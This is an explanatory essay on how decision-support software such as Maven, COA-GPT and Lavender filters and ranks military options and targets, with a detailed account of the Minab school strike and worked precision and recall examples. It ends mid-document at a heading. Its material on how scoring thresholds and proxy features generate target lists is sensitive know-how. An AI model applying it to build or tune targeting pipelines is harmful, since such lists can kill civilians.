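# How algorithmic filtering shapes military options before a commander decides

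## How commanders get information and options, and where software enters

Military commanders mostly decide from a distance. They get their information about the battlefield, and the plans they choose between, through a staff and increasingly through software, which collects data, scores and ranks it, and passes on a small part. Some filtering is necessary because nobody could read everything the sensors pick up, and much of it happens before the commander starts to weigh a decision.

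*The Triage Trap* (Talbert, 2026) describes an extreme case in which aircraft over a target area have only minutes of fuel left. The targeting screen is full of structures and heat signatures, and an AI system highlights a single building. The commander can approve a strike on that building or let the aircraft go home. The commander still gives the order, but the software's ranking has already determined which buildings were worth considering.

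Command and control is the military term for the wider activity. It covers a commander's exercise of authority over forces, along with the people, procedures and systems used to exercise it. The U.S. Air Force's *Air Force Doctrine Publication 3-0.1, Command and Control* (2025) ties it to "a properly designated commander" and lists personnel, facilities, equipment and communications among its systems. NATO's agreed definition, which NATO C2COE's *Mapping of C2* (2020) dates to 2017, covers commanders' authority, responsibilities and activities in directing forces. Both definitions concern who holds authority, but neither specifies what that person must be able to see. Talbert complains that doctrine on delegation assumes that person has a view of the options.

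*Meaningful Human Command* (Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues, 2026) reports that Australian doctrine lists responsibility, authority and accountability as things a commander has, and deciding and leading as things a commander does. Software that narrows the options takes over part of the deciding, but the commander keeps the same responsibility, authority and accountability.

A commander's staff are the officers who gather information, draft plans and turn decisions into orders. A course of action is one possible plan for carrying out a mission. A decision-support system is software that gives analyses, predictions or recommendations to the person making a decision. The decision space is the set of options that this person sees and regards as possible. In Talbert's example, it has shrunk to one building.

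### The planning sequence and its human filters

Military staffs filtered information and plans long before they had computers. A filter here means any stage, human or software, that removes, demotes or fails to pass on information or options. The U.S. Army's *ATP 5-0.2-1*, a December 2020 reference guide for staff officers, describes the planning sequence in enough detail to show where staffs filter.

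Planning begins with the mission and an analysis of what it requires. During that analysis the commander states which information is critical. Commanders typically set ten or fewer of these "critical information requirements", because scouts, surveillance aircraft and analysts are scarce. Some concern the enemy and the surroundings, and others concern the state of the commander's own forces. According to Bolton and Prescott's *Commander's Critical Information Requirements* (2024), any staff section can nominate a question about the enemy, the intelligence staff consolidates the nominations, and the commander approves the result. Intelligence officers then break each question into smaller ones and assign sensors to answer them.

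Bolton and Prescott recommend that the staff build the list backward, first working out which decisions the commander will probably face and then what information would trigger each one. The Army guide gives roughly this example: if the enemy breaks through a certain line and the 1st Battalion is at 60 percent of its combat power, commit the reserve. The method is efficient, but there may be no sensor collecting facts that bear on a decision nobody anticipated. Commanders also keep a separate list of serious events that the staff must report at once, even if no decision depends on them, and this catches some of what the first list misses.

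Commanders also narrow the options before the staff develops any plans. They approve a statement of the problem, and the U.S. Army acknowledges that "how the problem is formulated leads to particular solutions." In their planning guidance, they name courses of action they want the staff to examine and rule out those they will not accept. They approve the criteria for comparing plans, and any weights, at this early stage so that nobody can choose criteria later to favour a particular plan.

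Then the staff develops courses of action and screens them against five criteria. A plan is feasible if the unit can carry it out with the resources available, and acceptable if its benefits justify the losses or risk. It is suitable if it solves the problem and is legal and ethical. It is distinguishable if it differs significantly from the other plans, and complete if it covers the critical parts of the job from start to finish. The Marine Corps Association's *The Marine Corps Planning Process* gives nearly the same list, but its feasibility test also considers time and space. In the Marine Corps, a plan must also pass a second set of tests that the commander chooses. The Marine Corps University's *COA War Game* gives examples ranging from limits on casualties to political considerations.

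Leaders may reject a plan on the screening questions alone. This is probably the human filter that leaves the least trace, since the Army guide's outline for the briefing that follows has no item for plans the staff dropped. The screening tests also involve judgment. Feasibility relies on historical force ratios, such as three attackers to one defender for a deliberate attack, yet the guide calls comparisons of combat power "subjective at best". A plan that falls short of the ratio may still survive, because planners can ask for more troops, ask the commander to accept more risk elsewhere, or carry out the tasks one after another.

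At the briefing, the commander can select plans for further study, modify them, or combine parts of several. If the commander rejects them all, the staff starts again. Otherwise, the staff analyzes the remaining plans, often in a war game in which officers play out a friendly action, the enemy's reaction and a counteraction. Limited time filters the options at this stage. A moderately trained staff needs 30 to 45 minutes to describe the starting position, the same again for the first turn, and 30 minutes for each further turn. A two-turn game of a single plan therefore takes an hour and a half to two hours, and according to the guide, three hours is not enough to game three plans with several turns each.

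Finally, the staff compares the plans, usually in a table that scores each plan on each criterion. One common technique scores every criterion from 1 to 10 and adds up the scores. According to the guide, this can make a gallon of fuel equal to a casualty, so staffs should remind the commander of the definitions and raw results behind the scores. The staff recommends one plan, and the commander decides.

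### Where software enters

Staffs have used computers for some of this work for years. The Army guide ranks computer simulation as the most sophisticated form of plan analysis, and staffs running a war game commonly use a calculator that estimates casualties from each side's combat power. The newer systems take over work in sorting incoming information and drafting plans, the two stages where the most material is discarded.

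Talbert describes systems that search imagery, pick out likely targets and flag what looks most threatening, faster than people can check the results. The Maven Smart System, which Palantir built, is the US military's main platform for this work.

Software that drafts plans is at an earlier stage of development. *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Military Decision-Making Process* (Gallitelli, 2025) examines COA-GPT, an experimental program from the US Army's research laboratory. The program is built on a large language model, which learns patterns from huge amounts of text and uses them to produce new text. Officers describe the mission in words and images, and the program proposes a course of action and revises it in response to their comments. Once they approve a plan, the program simulates the fighting and scores the outcome. It adds points for destroying enemy units or taking key terrain,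 subtracts points for friendly units that are lost or retreat, and counts casualties on each side. So the same program develops the plan, runs the war game and supplies numbers for comparing plans.

Gallitelli notes that a commander and staff can usually evaluate two or three courses of action, while COA-GPT can generate dozens in seconds, where a staff might need hours or days. Software can therefore widen the choice as well as narrow it. But a commander with time for only three plans needs the list shortened first. If the program shortens it using its own scores, whatever those scores measure replaces the criteria the commander was supposed to approve. COA-GPT is an experiment, so it is evidence of what software can do in planning, but little evidence of how headquarters use it in war.

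Annett and Giordano (2026), in *Losing the Loop*, describe the same shift in general terms. As systems do more of the work of prioritising data, filtering information and laying out possible decisions, the person changes from a decision-maker into a supervisor. In the essay's second part, they sort systems into five levels of autonomy. At the lowest, software gathers data, finds patterns and makes recommendations, and a person decides directly. One level up, "advisory" software ranks options and shapes courses of action. From the third level on, systems carry out tasks themselves. Annett and Giordano place the narrowing of the decision space at the advisory level, even though software at that level fires no weapons. They add that early deployments in surveillance and reconnaissance have already shown the effect, but they name none, so their scheme is more useful for describing the problem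 than for showing how often it occurs.

### Omission and automation bias

The best-known worry about people who work with machines is automation bias, which means giving a machine's output more weight than it deserves when other evidence is visible. Talbert gives an example from the 2003 invasion of Iraq, when Patriot air-defence missile crews trusted an automated threat classification over human observations that contradicted it. This contributed to the shooting down of two friendly aircraft.

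The commander with the one highlighted building could not discount the alternatives, because they never arrived. This is omission, a failure in which a relevant fact or option never reaches the decision-maker. Talbert calls this pattern the "triage trap" when AI-enabled workflows produce it.

Automation bias differs from omission in that a calmer, more sceptical commander looking at the same screen could, at least in principle, have caught the mistake. Training in healthy distrust might therefore help against automation bias. When the system omits options, a sceptical commander has reason to refuse the one option shown but no way of knowing what the others were. That is why Talbert wants doctrine to require systems to show competing options.

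The two failures are not always easy to tell apart in real cases. Talbert allows that an alternative may be present "only nominally", under time limits that reduce approval to a procedural act. If an officer has twenty seconds and an option is three clicks away, that option could be counted as either shown or missing. Staffs also leave things out, as the planning sequence shows. But the two failures are still different in kind, and the difference matters in practice because a test of how people weigh the options on a screen cannot detect an option that was never there.

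### Two meanings of pre-shaping

Writers on this subject also use the term "pre-shaping decisions" in two senses. In *Decision-Based Artificial Intelligence and the Strategic Reordering of Military Power*, Annett (2026) uses it to describe how one force limits its opponent's choices. By filtering information, sequencing options and speeding up its own commitments, the force leaves its opponent with fewer possible responses and less time for politicians to step in. Annett sees this as an advantage to seek, and recommends that the US military treat the decision space as a domain of warfare.

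In the same essay, Annett observes that commanders on one's own side, too, increasingly understand the situation through machines. Annett does not call this pre-shaping, but it is the sense of the term that matters for command, because it narrows or orders the commander's options before the commander begins to weigh them. This can happen without anyone intending it, and the software a force uses to limit its enemy's options can also limit those of its own commander.

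The word needs a limit, though, or it covers everything. Hepworth and colleagues consider a system that merges sensor data into a shared picture but recommends nothing. They say this system still influences what a commander decides, as does every piece of information that anyone assesses. Influence alone is therefore too broad a test. The cases worth examining are those in which a stage drops an option or ranks it so low that nobody considers it.

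### In, on and near the loop

The usual reassurance about military AI is that a human remains "in the loop", meaning the system cannot act until a person approves. With a human "on the loop", the system acts on its own while a person watches and can intervene. *The End of the Loop* (DiNapoli, 2026) adds "off the loop", where no person is involved.

"Near the loop" is newer and less settled. *Synthesized Command & Control* (2026), an essay by Annett and Giordano in Breaking Defense, uses it to mean that AI works within a bounded niche while people move between approving and supervising as circumstances require. Three months earlier, Annett had used it to mean continuous human influence over framing, thresholds and intent. That earlier meaning extends to how the options came about, while the later one concerns when a person steps in.

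The more familiar labels lack that reach. They describe who can stop an action, so the commander with one building on the screen counts as fully in the loop. Annett and Giordano conclude that a request for final approval comes far too late, since algorithms may already have positioned forces and ranked targets by priority. DiNapoli goes further and argues that the idea of a human in the loop suited simpler, linear systems and is no longer useful. That seems right for planning software, because a person could be present or absent at many points between sensor and order, and one label cannot describe them all.

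Those points come in a rough order. Collection and access determine which data anyone can see. Scoring and ranking then prioritize some signals over others, and planners or programs, now including language models, turn the result into courses of action and discard most of what they could have proposed. A person then judges what is left, usually in a hurry. An adversary who understands the filter can tamper with it at any stage. What is removed before the commander's review affects how much of the decision still belongs to the commander, what the law can fairly require of the person who approves, and whether anyone can recover a discarded option.

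## Which information reaches the commander

Software can rank a piece of information only after someone connects the software to it. The earliest filter in a modern headquarters therefore depends mostly on which sensors and databases feed the screen, whether their records refer to the right objects, and how old those records are. Gaps at this stage are hard to notice because a map that lacks an important fact can look complete. The US military's Maven Smart System is a good example of how such a map is assembled. The American missile strike on a school in Minab, a town in southern Iran, shows the terrible harm that can result when the records behind a target are wrong.

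### How Maven builds one picture

Maven is a Pentagon programme that began in 2017 to bring AI to the armed forces. The Maven Smart System is the software platform that grew out of it, though most reporters call both "Maven". *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from CSIS, a Washington research institute, draws on public demonstrations, Katrina Manson's book about the programme and unpublished documents from Palantir.

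Drone video, radar, intercepted signals and written documents often come from platforms with their own data formats. Analysts used to consult several separate systems, sometimes reading printouts from terminals in different places. Maven combines the feeds on one map. At US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, it drew on 179 data sources in 2024, and industry sources told CSIS that the number has risen significantly since.

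A feed is of little use until someone links it to a particular thing on the ground. For fixed sites, the US military does this with a database of potential targets maintained by the Defense Intelligence Agency. Newswav's *Old intelligence and AI?* explains that each target has a "basic encyclopedia" number. Military agencies and commands must keep the intelligence under that number up to date. If they don't, a school that has moved into a former navy building can still appear under the building's old description, at the correct coordinates.

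Maven relies on computer vision to find things that move or that nobody has catalogued. Its models search live drone and satellite video and put a yellow box around whatever they classify as a potential target, and analysts confirm or correct the labels. Analysts are much less likely to catch a vehicle that the software missed than one it mislabeled, because they would have to be studying that part of the video for some other reason.

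The user sees the result as a single live map. In the Pentagon's demonstrations, a user selects a detected target and the platform lists aircraft or other weapons that could strike it. An algorithm can rank these options. The user can compare time to strike, distance and fuel, order the strike and watch its effects in the same program.

Language models add a layer that works mainly on text. One tool lets users analyse documents they have uploaded, another provides assistants loaded with the organisation's own information, and a third lets users build new functions without writing code. Sean Batir, who was Maven's chief technology officer at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, told Manson that the models can also take in thousands of computer-vision detections and find patterns in them over time. These tools save a great deal of reading, but they also filter information, because an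 analyst who reads a summary of forty documents sees only what the model included.

Different officers may see different maps. Maven includes a tool for deciding which intelligence allies may receive and sending it to them, so what an allied officer sees depends on disclosure rules as well as sensors.

Maven has spread quickly. In March 2026 Deputy Defense Secretary Steve Feinberg wrote that it would become a programme of record, which gives it a formal place in the Pentagon's budget. Features still in development in 2024 are now widely used in every service. CSIS estimates that Maven has roughly 80,000 users, but it extrapolated this figure from 20,000 in May 2025 and Palantir's claim that the number doubles every six months. Croxton (2026) reports in *Maven is becoming the Pentagon’s everything app* that by September the Pentagon's AI chief was saying Maven had replaced "six, eight, ten"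 data-analysis systems.

Replacing that many systems probably makes each gap matter more. Analysts wasted a lot of time moving between eight programs by hand, but they might have noticed when two of the programs showed conflicting information. Software that merges the feeds has to resolve such a conflict or display it, and the user may be unable to tell which it has done.

### Why militaries want it

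One argument for Maven is that analysts can't review all the imagery the military collects. During the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan, some drones filmed around the clock and no analyst ever reviewed the footage. In 2022 the chief technology officer of Maxar, a commercial satellite company, told CSIS that one analyst would need 85 years to go through a single day of the company's images. About 31,000 analysts would have to work every day to keep up with Maxar alone, and the Pentagon collects far more. It is therefore fair to compare Maven with a staff that would leave most of the images unseen, without anyone having chosen which ones.

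Gathering data also used to leave analysts little time to analyse it. Drew Cukor, the retired Marine colonel who was Project Maven's founding director, recalls that analysts spent about 97 percent of their time gathering data and 3 percent analysing it. Cukor has an obvious interest in the programme's reputation, and the figures sound like a rough guess. But if they are roughly right, software that cut gathering time by a tenth would give analysts about four times as long for analysis.

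In exercises that the Army's 18th Airborne Corps held in 2023 and 2024, a targeting cell of roughly 20 people using Maven matched the performance of a cell from the 2003 invasion of Iraq that had more than 2,000 staff. CSIS concludes that Maven can speed up decisions "without sacrificing analytical rigor or judgment quality". The exercises support the claim about speed, but they are weaker evidence on quality because an exercise doesn't rely on decades of neglected records, as a real operation might.

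According to Air Force Times, Pentagon data that Bloomberg published in 2024 showed that Maven correctly identified objects roughly 60 percent of the time, compared with 84 percent for human analysts. In bad weather or poor visibility, Maven's rate fell below 30 percent. These numbers are old for this field, and CSIS reports that performance has improved dramatically since. A single accuracy figure also doesn't distinguish false labels from missed objects. A Ukrainian source in the same Air Force Times article says that automatic targeting finds fewer than half of the targets in Ukraine because of camouflage.

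These percentages all describe how a model interprets an image. At a fixed site, the problem may instead be a written record that nobody has checked for years.

### The record of the building in Minab

Most of what the public knows about the American side of the Minab strike comes from unnamed officials, because the Pentagon has not released its inquiry. These officials are the source for the 2019 note, the warnings in the database and the inquiry's findings about AI. The satellite images and the school's website are public.

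Images from 2013 show the school and a base of Iran's Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps in the same compound. According to Harici's *Senior US military officers ignored system alerts on obsolete targets* (2026), which summarizes a CNN report, a fence separated them by 2016 and the school had its own entrance. Chennamkulath (2026) reports in *How an AI-assisted 'Kill Chain' led to the Minab school strike* that a playground and sports markings also appeared years before the attack. The school had been online for years, and Reuters' *Bombed Iranian girls' school had vivid website and yearslong online presence* describes dozens of photographs of the children there and a wall with bright murals facing the base.

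The US military had classified the building as an Iranian naval facility. In 2019 an intelligence analyst noticed that the site had changed and flagged it in a digital tool. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, which summarises a Los Angeles Times report, reports that this tool was not linked to the official target database, so the information never reached commanders. People reviewed the building several times afterwards, but nobody updated the database.

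The Decoder also cites a New York Times finding that the imagery behind the strike was seven years old. If so, it dated from about 2019, when the fence had already been up for about three years. The age of the imagery would then be only part of the explanation, because a careful reviewer could still have seen the fence in it. But everyone had already taken the building's identity from the record.

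The official database, MIDB, dates from the 1980s and still relies heavily on manual updates. Its automated replacement, MARS, is years behind schedule. The US Government Accountability Office pointed out long-standing deficiencies in 2020, and in Syria in the mid-2010s some target data was 10 or 20 years old. At least two other intelligence databases have never been connected to the official one. The failure at Minab was therefore part of a wider problem. Maven's 179 sources could not make up for it, because a platform can connect to many feeds and still miss the one tool where someone recorded the correct information.

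### From the target list to the strike

As the war approached, officials and analysts had thousands of targets to update and could not finish in time. They started with moving targets that US forces would probably strike early and places that posed an immediate threat to American troops, and gave fixed facilities lower priority. This order makes sense because a missile launcher can move within hours, but a fixed building's use can also change, and the record for the Guard Corps facility beside the school was more than ten years old.

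Central Command also had fewer people who might have caught the mistake. Harici reports that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth's cuts had reduced its civilian-harm staff from ten specialists to one full-time employee.

Both MIDB and MARS carried warnings that the information on the Iranian targets was old and needed updating before use. Common Dreams quotes CNN's report as saying that the intelligence "needed to be re-vetted". Only a senior officer could approve a target for the strike list, and CNN's three sources say that senior commanders went ahead despite the warnings. Two of the sources say they did so for "expediency", in a rush to supply targets at the start of the war. A later CNN report by Cohen, *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*, repeats this and adds that the decision contributed directly to the strike on the school.

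American procedure has one more check, an optional step called "target vetting," which tests whether the intelligence behind a target is accurate. A former senior intelligence official told the Los Angeles Times that it would be unthinkable to skip it on the first day of a new campaign. Central Command reviewed targets before the war, but it is unclear whether anyone asked for this vetting.

CNN's *US strike likely hit a school in Iran due to outdated intelligence* reports that Central Command created the coordinates for the strike from outdated Defense Intelligence Agency information, citing two people briefed on the inquiry's preliminary findings. American and Israeli strikes across Iran began at 9.45 a.m. local time on 28 February. According to Amnesty International (2026), the governor of Hormozgan province says the school was hit an hour later. Airwars (2026), a group that investigates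 civilian harm, counted at least two missiles that struck the school and a pharmacy next to it. Other missiles hit at least six buildings inside the military compound.

Counts of the dead differ. Airwars identified victims by name where it could, linking siblings and parents through family trees, and counted at least 157 killed and 95 wounded. A United Nations mission also reported 157 deaths. Iranian state media reported that 168 children and 14 teachers were killed, 182 in total, while other Iranian officials gave a total of 175. Bloomberg reported more than 150 dead, at least 123 of them children. In every count, most of the dead were children.

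### The investigation and the new procedures

A US official told the Associated Press (2026) that the military had evidence almost immediately of a strike on the school site. Within a week, analysts had completed the first two stages of the usual damage assessment, which indicated that the United States was responsible. In the third stage, the Defense Intelligence Agency normally reviews all the relevant imagery and other intelligence. Cohen's sources say nobody had ordered that stage by early July, and that they knew of no precedent for skipping it after such a notable strike. A US official countered that an independent inquiry was meant to replace the third stage, and that it took a long time because the failures went back years.

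The officer in charge of the inquiry submitted a report to Central Command in April. Central Command has kept it since, and sources told Cohen that only a handful of officers could see the interview findings. If so, commanders still choosing targets in Iran could not learn from them. People with the power to classify information, rather than software, did the filtering in this case.

Politicians outside the Pentagon have also had to rely on press reports. In a July letter to Hegseth, Senator Kaine (2026) objected that a school had been on "lists of verified targets" even though an analyst had raised concerns as early as 2019. A target can stay labeled "verified" after the check that justified the label is no longer valid.

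By September, Central Command had tightened its targeting procedures and expanded its use of AI to verify intelligence, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (2026). The US military had still not officially accepted responsibility.

### The dispute over the cause

In the first days after the strike, many critics blamed AI. The New York Times (2026) reported in March that officials thought new technology was unlikely to be the cause and that a common human error was more likely. Albergotti (2026) made the fullest argument for this view a week later in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, published on the news site Semafor, citing former military officials and people familiar with parts of the campaign.

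They reason that the Guard Corps compound was a fixed site, which planners would have chosen in advance from a list the United States had built over decades, while AI currently helps mostly with unknown or moving targets. People overlooked the new walls and entrance in the satellite images, and they either missed public information about the school or failed to enter it in the database. Software might well have done better, since it can compare old and new images pixel by pixel, and even a scan of Iranian business listings turned up the school.

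Albergotti's article is persuasive about where the false record came from. Its account of the days before the strike is less secure because much of it describes what reviewers normally do. They "would have" looked at the targets again in the last 24 to 48 hours and sent anything odd for a computer-vision check. It is unclear whether anyone requested such a check. The article also appeared almost four months before CNN reported the bypassed warnings. Albergotti wrote that reviewers with outdated information had little reason to doubt that the site was military, but if CNN's sources are right, the database had given them one.

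Crootof (2026), in *Blame the Pentagon, Not AI, for Preventable Targeting Mistakes*, agrees that bad data is the likely cause but blames Pentagon leadership. After experts found that misidentification caused half of all civilian-harm incidents in Afghanistan, the Pentagon adopted a formal policy on civilian harm and hired about 166 people to carry it out. Under Hegseth, it scrapped the policy and the posts. Crootof warns that AI turns bad data into bad results faster and on a larger scale, but argues that blaming the technology would be a mistake even if an inquiry confirmed that AI played a part, because it would distract from how the Pentagon selects targets.

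Bloomberg's September account of the unreleased inquiry, which cites officials familiar with the findings, gives AI a larger role. In Chennamkulath's summary, the officials describe a chain of failures: outdated intelligence, a wrong classification of the site, compressed timelines, and heavy reliance on AI-enabled systems. Erfan (2026), in *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children*, adds staffing cuts. That headline goes further than the findings, since the article itself lists AI as one of several causes. Bloomberg also reported that Maven had recommended the school site as a target, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). The view in that headline is the opinion of David Petraeus, a retired general, who did not claim to have seen the inquiry's findings.

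These accounts conflict less than their headlines suggest. If Maven was working from an old target list, a site could have been both on that list and among Maven's recommendations. The false description would then be a human error that the software passed on and made more prominent. In November, former officials made a similar point about the war in general to O'Connor (2026), in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*. They said that the systems had largely worked as programmed and that the people behind them may have been unable to keep up.

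The two sides disagree about what people would have done without the software. If officers left out a check because they trusted Maven to have done it, reliance on AI helped cause the strike, whoever wrote the record. If they would have skipped the check anyway because their superiors wanted targets quickly, AI mattered much less. The warnings CNN described fit the second explanation a little better, because commanders went ahead despite being warned to check. But the inquiry reportedly found heavy reliance on AI, and its investigators have interviewed the people involved. Until the Pentagon publishes the report, outsiders can't say how much weight that finding deserves.

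### Did a language model propose targets?

Reports also conflict on the role of Claude, Anthropic's language model, which supplied Maven's text tools while Anthropic was in a contract dispute with the Pentagon. The Decoder repeats earlier reports that Claude suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. The New York Times wrote that Claude "does not directly create targets" but works with Maven and other software to identify "points of interest" for intelligence officers. According to Albergotti, Claude scans and summarises documents, and Maven suggests possible targets.

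This is partly a disagreement about words, since a point of interest that an officer accepts without much thought is close to a suggested target. The figure for Claude is also suspicious. O'Connor reports that more than 1,000 targets were hit in the first 24 hours with Maven's help, so the figure may be the whole operation's output, attributed to Claude. Amnesty International USA notes that Anthropic's chief executive admitted in a Bloomberg interview that he did not know whether or how the military had used the company's software to select targets in Iran. None of these reports shows that a language model picked the school.

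### What was hidden and what was overridden

Two different failures combined at Minab. One was a complete omission, since nothing in the target record showed that the analyst's 2019 note existed.

The machine displayed warnings, and people chose to proceed. This doesn't fit automation bias very well either, since people discounted the machine's warnings. They did trust the target record, but a person had written it long before the war.

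Still, the warnings indicated only that the information was old, not that the building was a school. An officer could have found that out only by doing the checking that the flag was meant to prompt. But many records carried out-of-date intelligence, so a flag on this one gave an officer no particular reason to stop at Minab. This makes the commanders' choice easier to understand, if not to excuse. According to the reports, the warnings were in the target-development system. It is unclear from the reports whether they also appeared on the Maven map, where a user might have seen the site as one of hundreds of markers.

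Connecting the databases would have delivered the 2019 note to the people who needed it. An automatic comparison with a public service such as Google Maps, which some targeting experts have proposed, might have produced a specific warning ("this site may be a school") instead of a general one about age. That would be an improvement, and Central Command's new AI checks may do something similar. But the comparison could only identify places that appear on the public map, and many places where civilians gather are not on any map.

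Better connections do little to stop a commander who sees a warning from approving the target anyway. Jack Shanahan, the retired general who once led Project Maven, told the Los Angeles Times that a command has no excuse for failing to verify its intelligence. He also said the targeting profession had withered for two decades, and that by 2017 he could barely find people to do the work. A system that produces more warnings needs more targeting staff to act on them.

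## How signals are scored and ranked

Decision-support systems score records to cut a huge number of them down to a list that people have time to read. Even when the data are correct and complete, a commander may never see an important item because a model gave it a low score. The method is much the same for people, vehicles and buildings, and simple arithmetic can show what it misses.

### From features to a list

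A scoring model uses features, which are recorded facts about a person or thing, such as how often someone changes phones. The model combines these features into one score for each person or thing. Someone then sets a threshold, the minimum score needed to appear on the list.

Few features are strong evidence on their own. Wolf (2025), in *Applying Precautions in Target Verification with AI Decision Support Systems*, distinguishes features that make a person a lawful target, such as carrying ammunition for an armed group, from proxies that tend to accompany them. A uniform is an excellent proxy in a war where all soldiers wear one, but when fighters hide among civilians, a system has to combine many weak proxies. In Wolf's invented example, a person who shows all ten of a system's proxy features has a 90 percent chance of being a real target. With nine features the chance might be 80 or 75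 percent, depending on which one is missing, and with eight it might be 70 percent. A feature can also lower the chance, as being female might, for instance, to 0.1 percent.

A display can also show only a fixed number of items, say the fifty with the highest scores, so weak candidates make the list on a quiet day and strong ones are left off on a busy day. Colour can add another cutoff. If a screen shows scores of 80 and above in red and lower ones in yellow, items at 80 and 79 look quite different, although the model scored them almost the same.

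### What a good filter hides

Suppose an intelligence staff is looking for 1,000 people in a population of 100,000. Its system identifies 90 percent of them and wrongly flags 1 percent of everyone else. The resulting list of 1,890 people contains 900 who are relevant and 990 who are not.

Recall is the share of truly relevant items that a filter passes on, which here is 90 percent. Precision is the share of passed-on items that are relevant, which here is 900 out of 1,890, or 48 percent. More than half the names on the list are therefore wrong.

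This happens even though the system wrongly flags only 1 percent of irrelevant people, because the base rate, the share of the population that is relevant, is so low. Irrelevant people outnumber relevant ones by 99 to 1, so a small error rate among them still produces a lot of names. If the same population contained 10,000 relevant people, precision would be 91 percent. If it contained only 100, precision would be 8 percent. Precision measured in a district with many fighters is therefore a poor guide to precision in a district with few.

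Accuracy, the share of all cases a system gets right, is even less helpful. The system in the example classifies about 98.9 percent of the population correctly, but a system that flagged nobody would get about 99 percent right.

The system hides the other 98,110 people, 100 of whom are relevant. A perfect reviewer with unlimited time could remove all 990 wrong names from the list, but would be left with 900 people and no information about the missing 100. Spot checks would find few of them, since a random sample of 1,000 hidden people would contain about one.

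Order also matters, because reviewers usually have limited time. An officer who spends a minute on each entry needs more than 31 hours to review the whole list and gets through only 480 entries in an eight-hour shift. Everyone ranked lower passed the threshold but goes unreviewed during that shift, just as if they had failed it.

### Moving the threshold

The staff can change the threshold without changing the model. The table adds a stricter and a looser setting to the same invented population.

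| Threshold | Relevant people shown | Irrelevant people shown | Total shown | Precision | Relevant people hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 600 | 99 | 699 | 86% | 400 |
| Middle | 900 | 990 | 1,890 | 48% | 100 |
| Loose | 970 | 4,950 | 5,920 | 16% | 30 |

Moving from the middle setting to the loose one adds 70 relevant people and 3,960 irrelevant ones to the list, or about 57 irrelevant people for each relevant one. The people added by lowering the threshold are much less likely to be relevant, on average, than those already on the list.

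Wolf describes the same trade-off, starting with a strict requirement. Suppose 99 percent of people who match every proxy feature are real targets, but only half of the real targets match every feature. A system that requires a full match will then miss half the real targets. Relaxing the requirement to 90 percent of the features finds more targets but also flags more civilians.

Wolf uses "rate of false positives" for the share of flagged people who are not targets, which is 52 percent at the middle setting. Statisticians usually define the false positive rate as the share of non-targets who get flagged, which is 1 percent at the same setting. An officer who hears that a system has "one percent false positives" therefore needs to ask which measure is meant.

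The right threshold depends on what happens to the people on the list. A loose threshold is reasonable for choosing whom analysts should look at more closely, because a mistake mostly wastes analysts' time, though surveillance also harms people. If a staff uses the list to choose whom to bomb, a mistake can kill a civilian and everyone else in the house. The danger is that a staff sets the threshold for closer analysis and then uses the same list for bombing.

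Demand for more targets lowers the threshold. The hypothetical population contains only 1,000 relevant people, but a commander who orders 5,000 targets can still get them because the system scores everyone and the threshold can always be lowered.

### Several filters in a row

Most information passes through more than one filter before it reaches a commander. A sensor has to detect something, a model has to score it highly, an analyst has to pass it on and a staff officer has to include it in the briefing. Suppose there are 1,000 relevant people, and each stage keeps 90 percent of those that reach it. If the stages make their mistakes independently, 900 people remain after the first stage, 810 after the second, 729 after the third and 656 after the fourth. Together the stages lose about a third of the relevant people, even though each stage looks good on its own.

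Real stages probably aren't independent. If all four miss the same 100 of 1,000 people, 900 remain, but if each misses a different 100, only 600 do. It is hard to tell how much the misses overlap without following individual records through the whole chain, and the office that runs one stage may have no reason to do that.

Militaries often respond to worries about a scoring system by citing the human checks that follow it. Those checks can raise precision, sometimes by a lot, by removing false alarms. But they can't raise recall unless someone goes back to the original data, because each stage receives only what the earlier ones passed on.

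### Lavender

The best-known system of this kind is Lavender, which the Israeli military reportedly used in Gaza after the Hamas-led attack of 7 October 2023. Most of what the public knows about it comes from *‘Lavender’* (Abraham, 2024), an investigation for +972 Magazine and Local Call based on anonymous accounts from six Israeli intelligence officers.

According to these officers, Lavender rated almost every person in Gaza from 1 to 100 on how likely they were to be active in the military wing of Hamas or Palestinian Islamic Jihad. It drew on mass surveillance of most of the territory's 2.3 million residents. A book by the commander of Unit 8200, an Israeli intelligence unit, describes a similar machine without naming Lavender. The book's examples of incriminating features include being in a WhatsApp group with a known militant, changing phones every few months and moving house often.

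In Woodcock and Rehak's interview *Civilian harm is pre-programmed into the system* (2026), Rehak, a computer scientist, explains the method, which engineers call positive-unlabeled learning. The model learns from data on a few confirmed militants, then rates everyone else, whose status is unknown, by statistical similarity to them. It has no set of confirmed civilians to learn from. Because the rating measures similarity, a rating of 80 does not necessarily mean an 80 percent chance that someone is a militant. To turn the rating into a probability, analysts would need a good estimate of how many militants there are in Gaza (the base rate).

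Scoring people by likeness also produced predictable mistakes. Abraham's sources said Lavender sometimes flagged police and civil defence workers, relatives of militants, people with the same name and nickname as a militant, and people using a militant's old phone. One source, who worked with the team that trained Lavender, said the training data included employees of the Hamas-run Internal Security Ministry, among them civil defence workers. If so, the model was trained to flag some of the people it should have excluded.

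At its peak, Lavender marked about 37,000 people as potential targets. A senior officer called B. told Abraham that the number changed all the time because it depended on "where you set the bar of what a Hamas operative is". The figure is therefore not an estimate of how many militants there were. B. said officers were under constant pressure from people shouting "Bring us more targets", and attacked at a lower threshold on days without enough targets.

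B.'s account mixes two changes that have different effects. Lowering the threshold adds people to the list who look less like militants. Widening the definition of a Hamas operative changes who counts as a correct match, so a police officer previously counted as an error can now be counted as correct. Measured precision might then hold steady or even rise while the list includes more people who pose little danger to soldiers.

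The pressure for more targets may have started with the prime minister. Ben Daniel (2026), in *Israel's leaders vowed to wipe out Gaza. AI made it possible*, cites a newspaper account of a cabinet meeting about 48 hours into the war. When the chief of staff reported that 1,500 targets had been struck, Prime Minister Netanyahu asked, "Why not 5,000 targets?" He was told that the army did not have 5,000 approved targets. By day 35, the army said it had attacked 15,000. Ben Daniel argues that AI closed the gap. The timing is consistent with this, but the total doesn't show how many targets came from software or from a lowered threshold.

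### The "90 percent" and the 20 seconds

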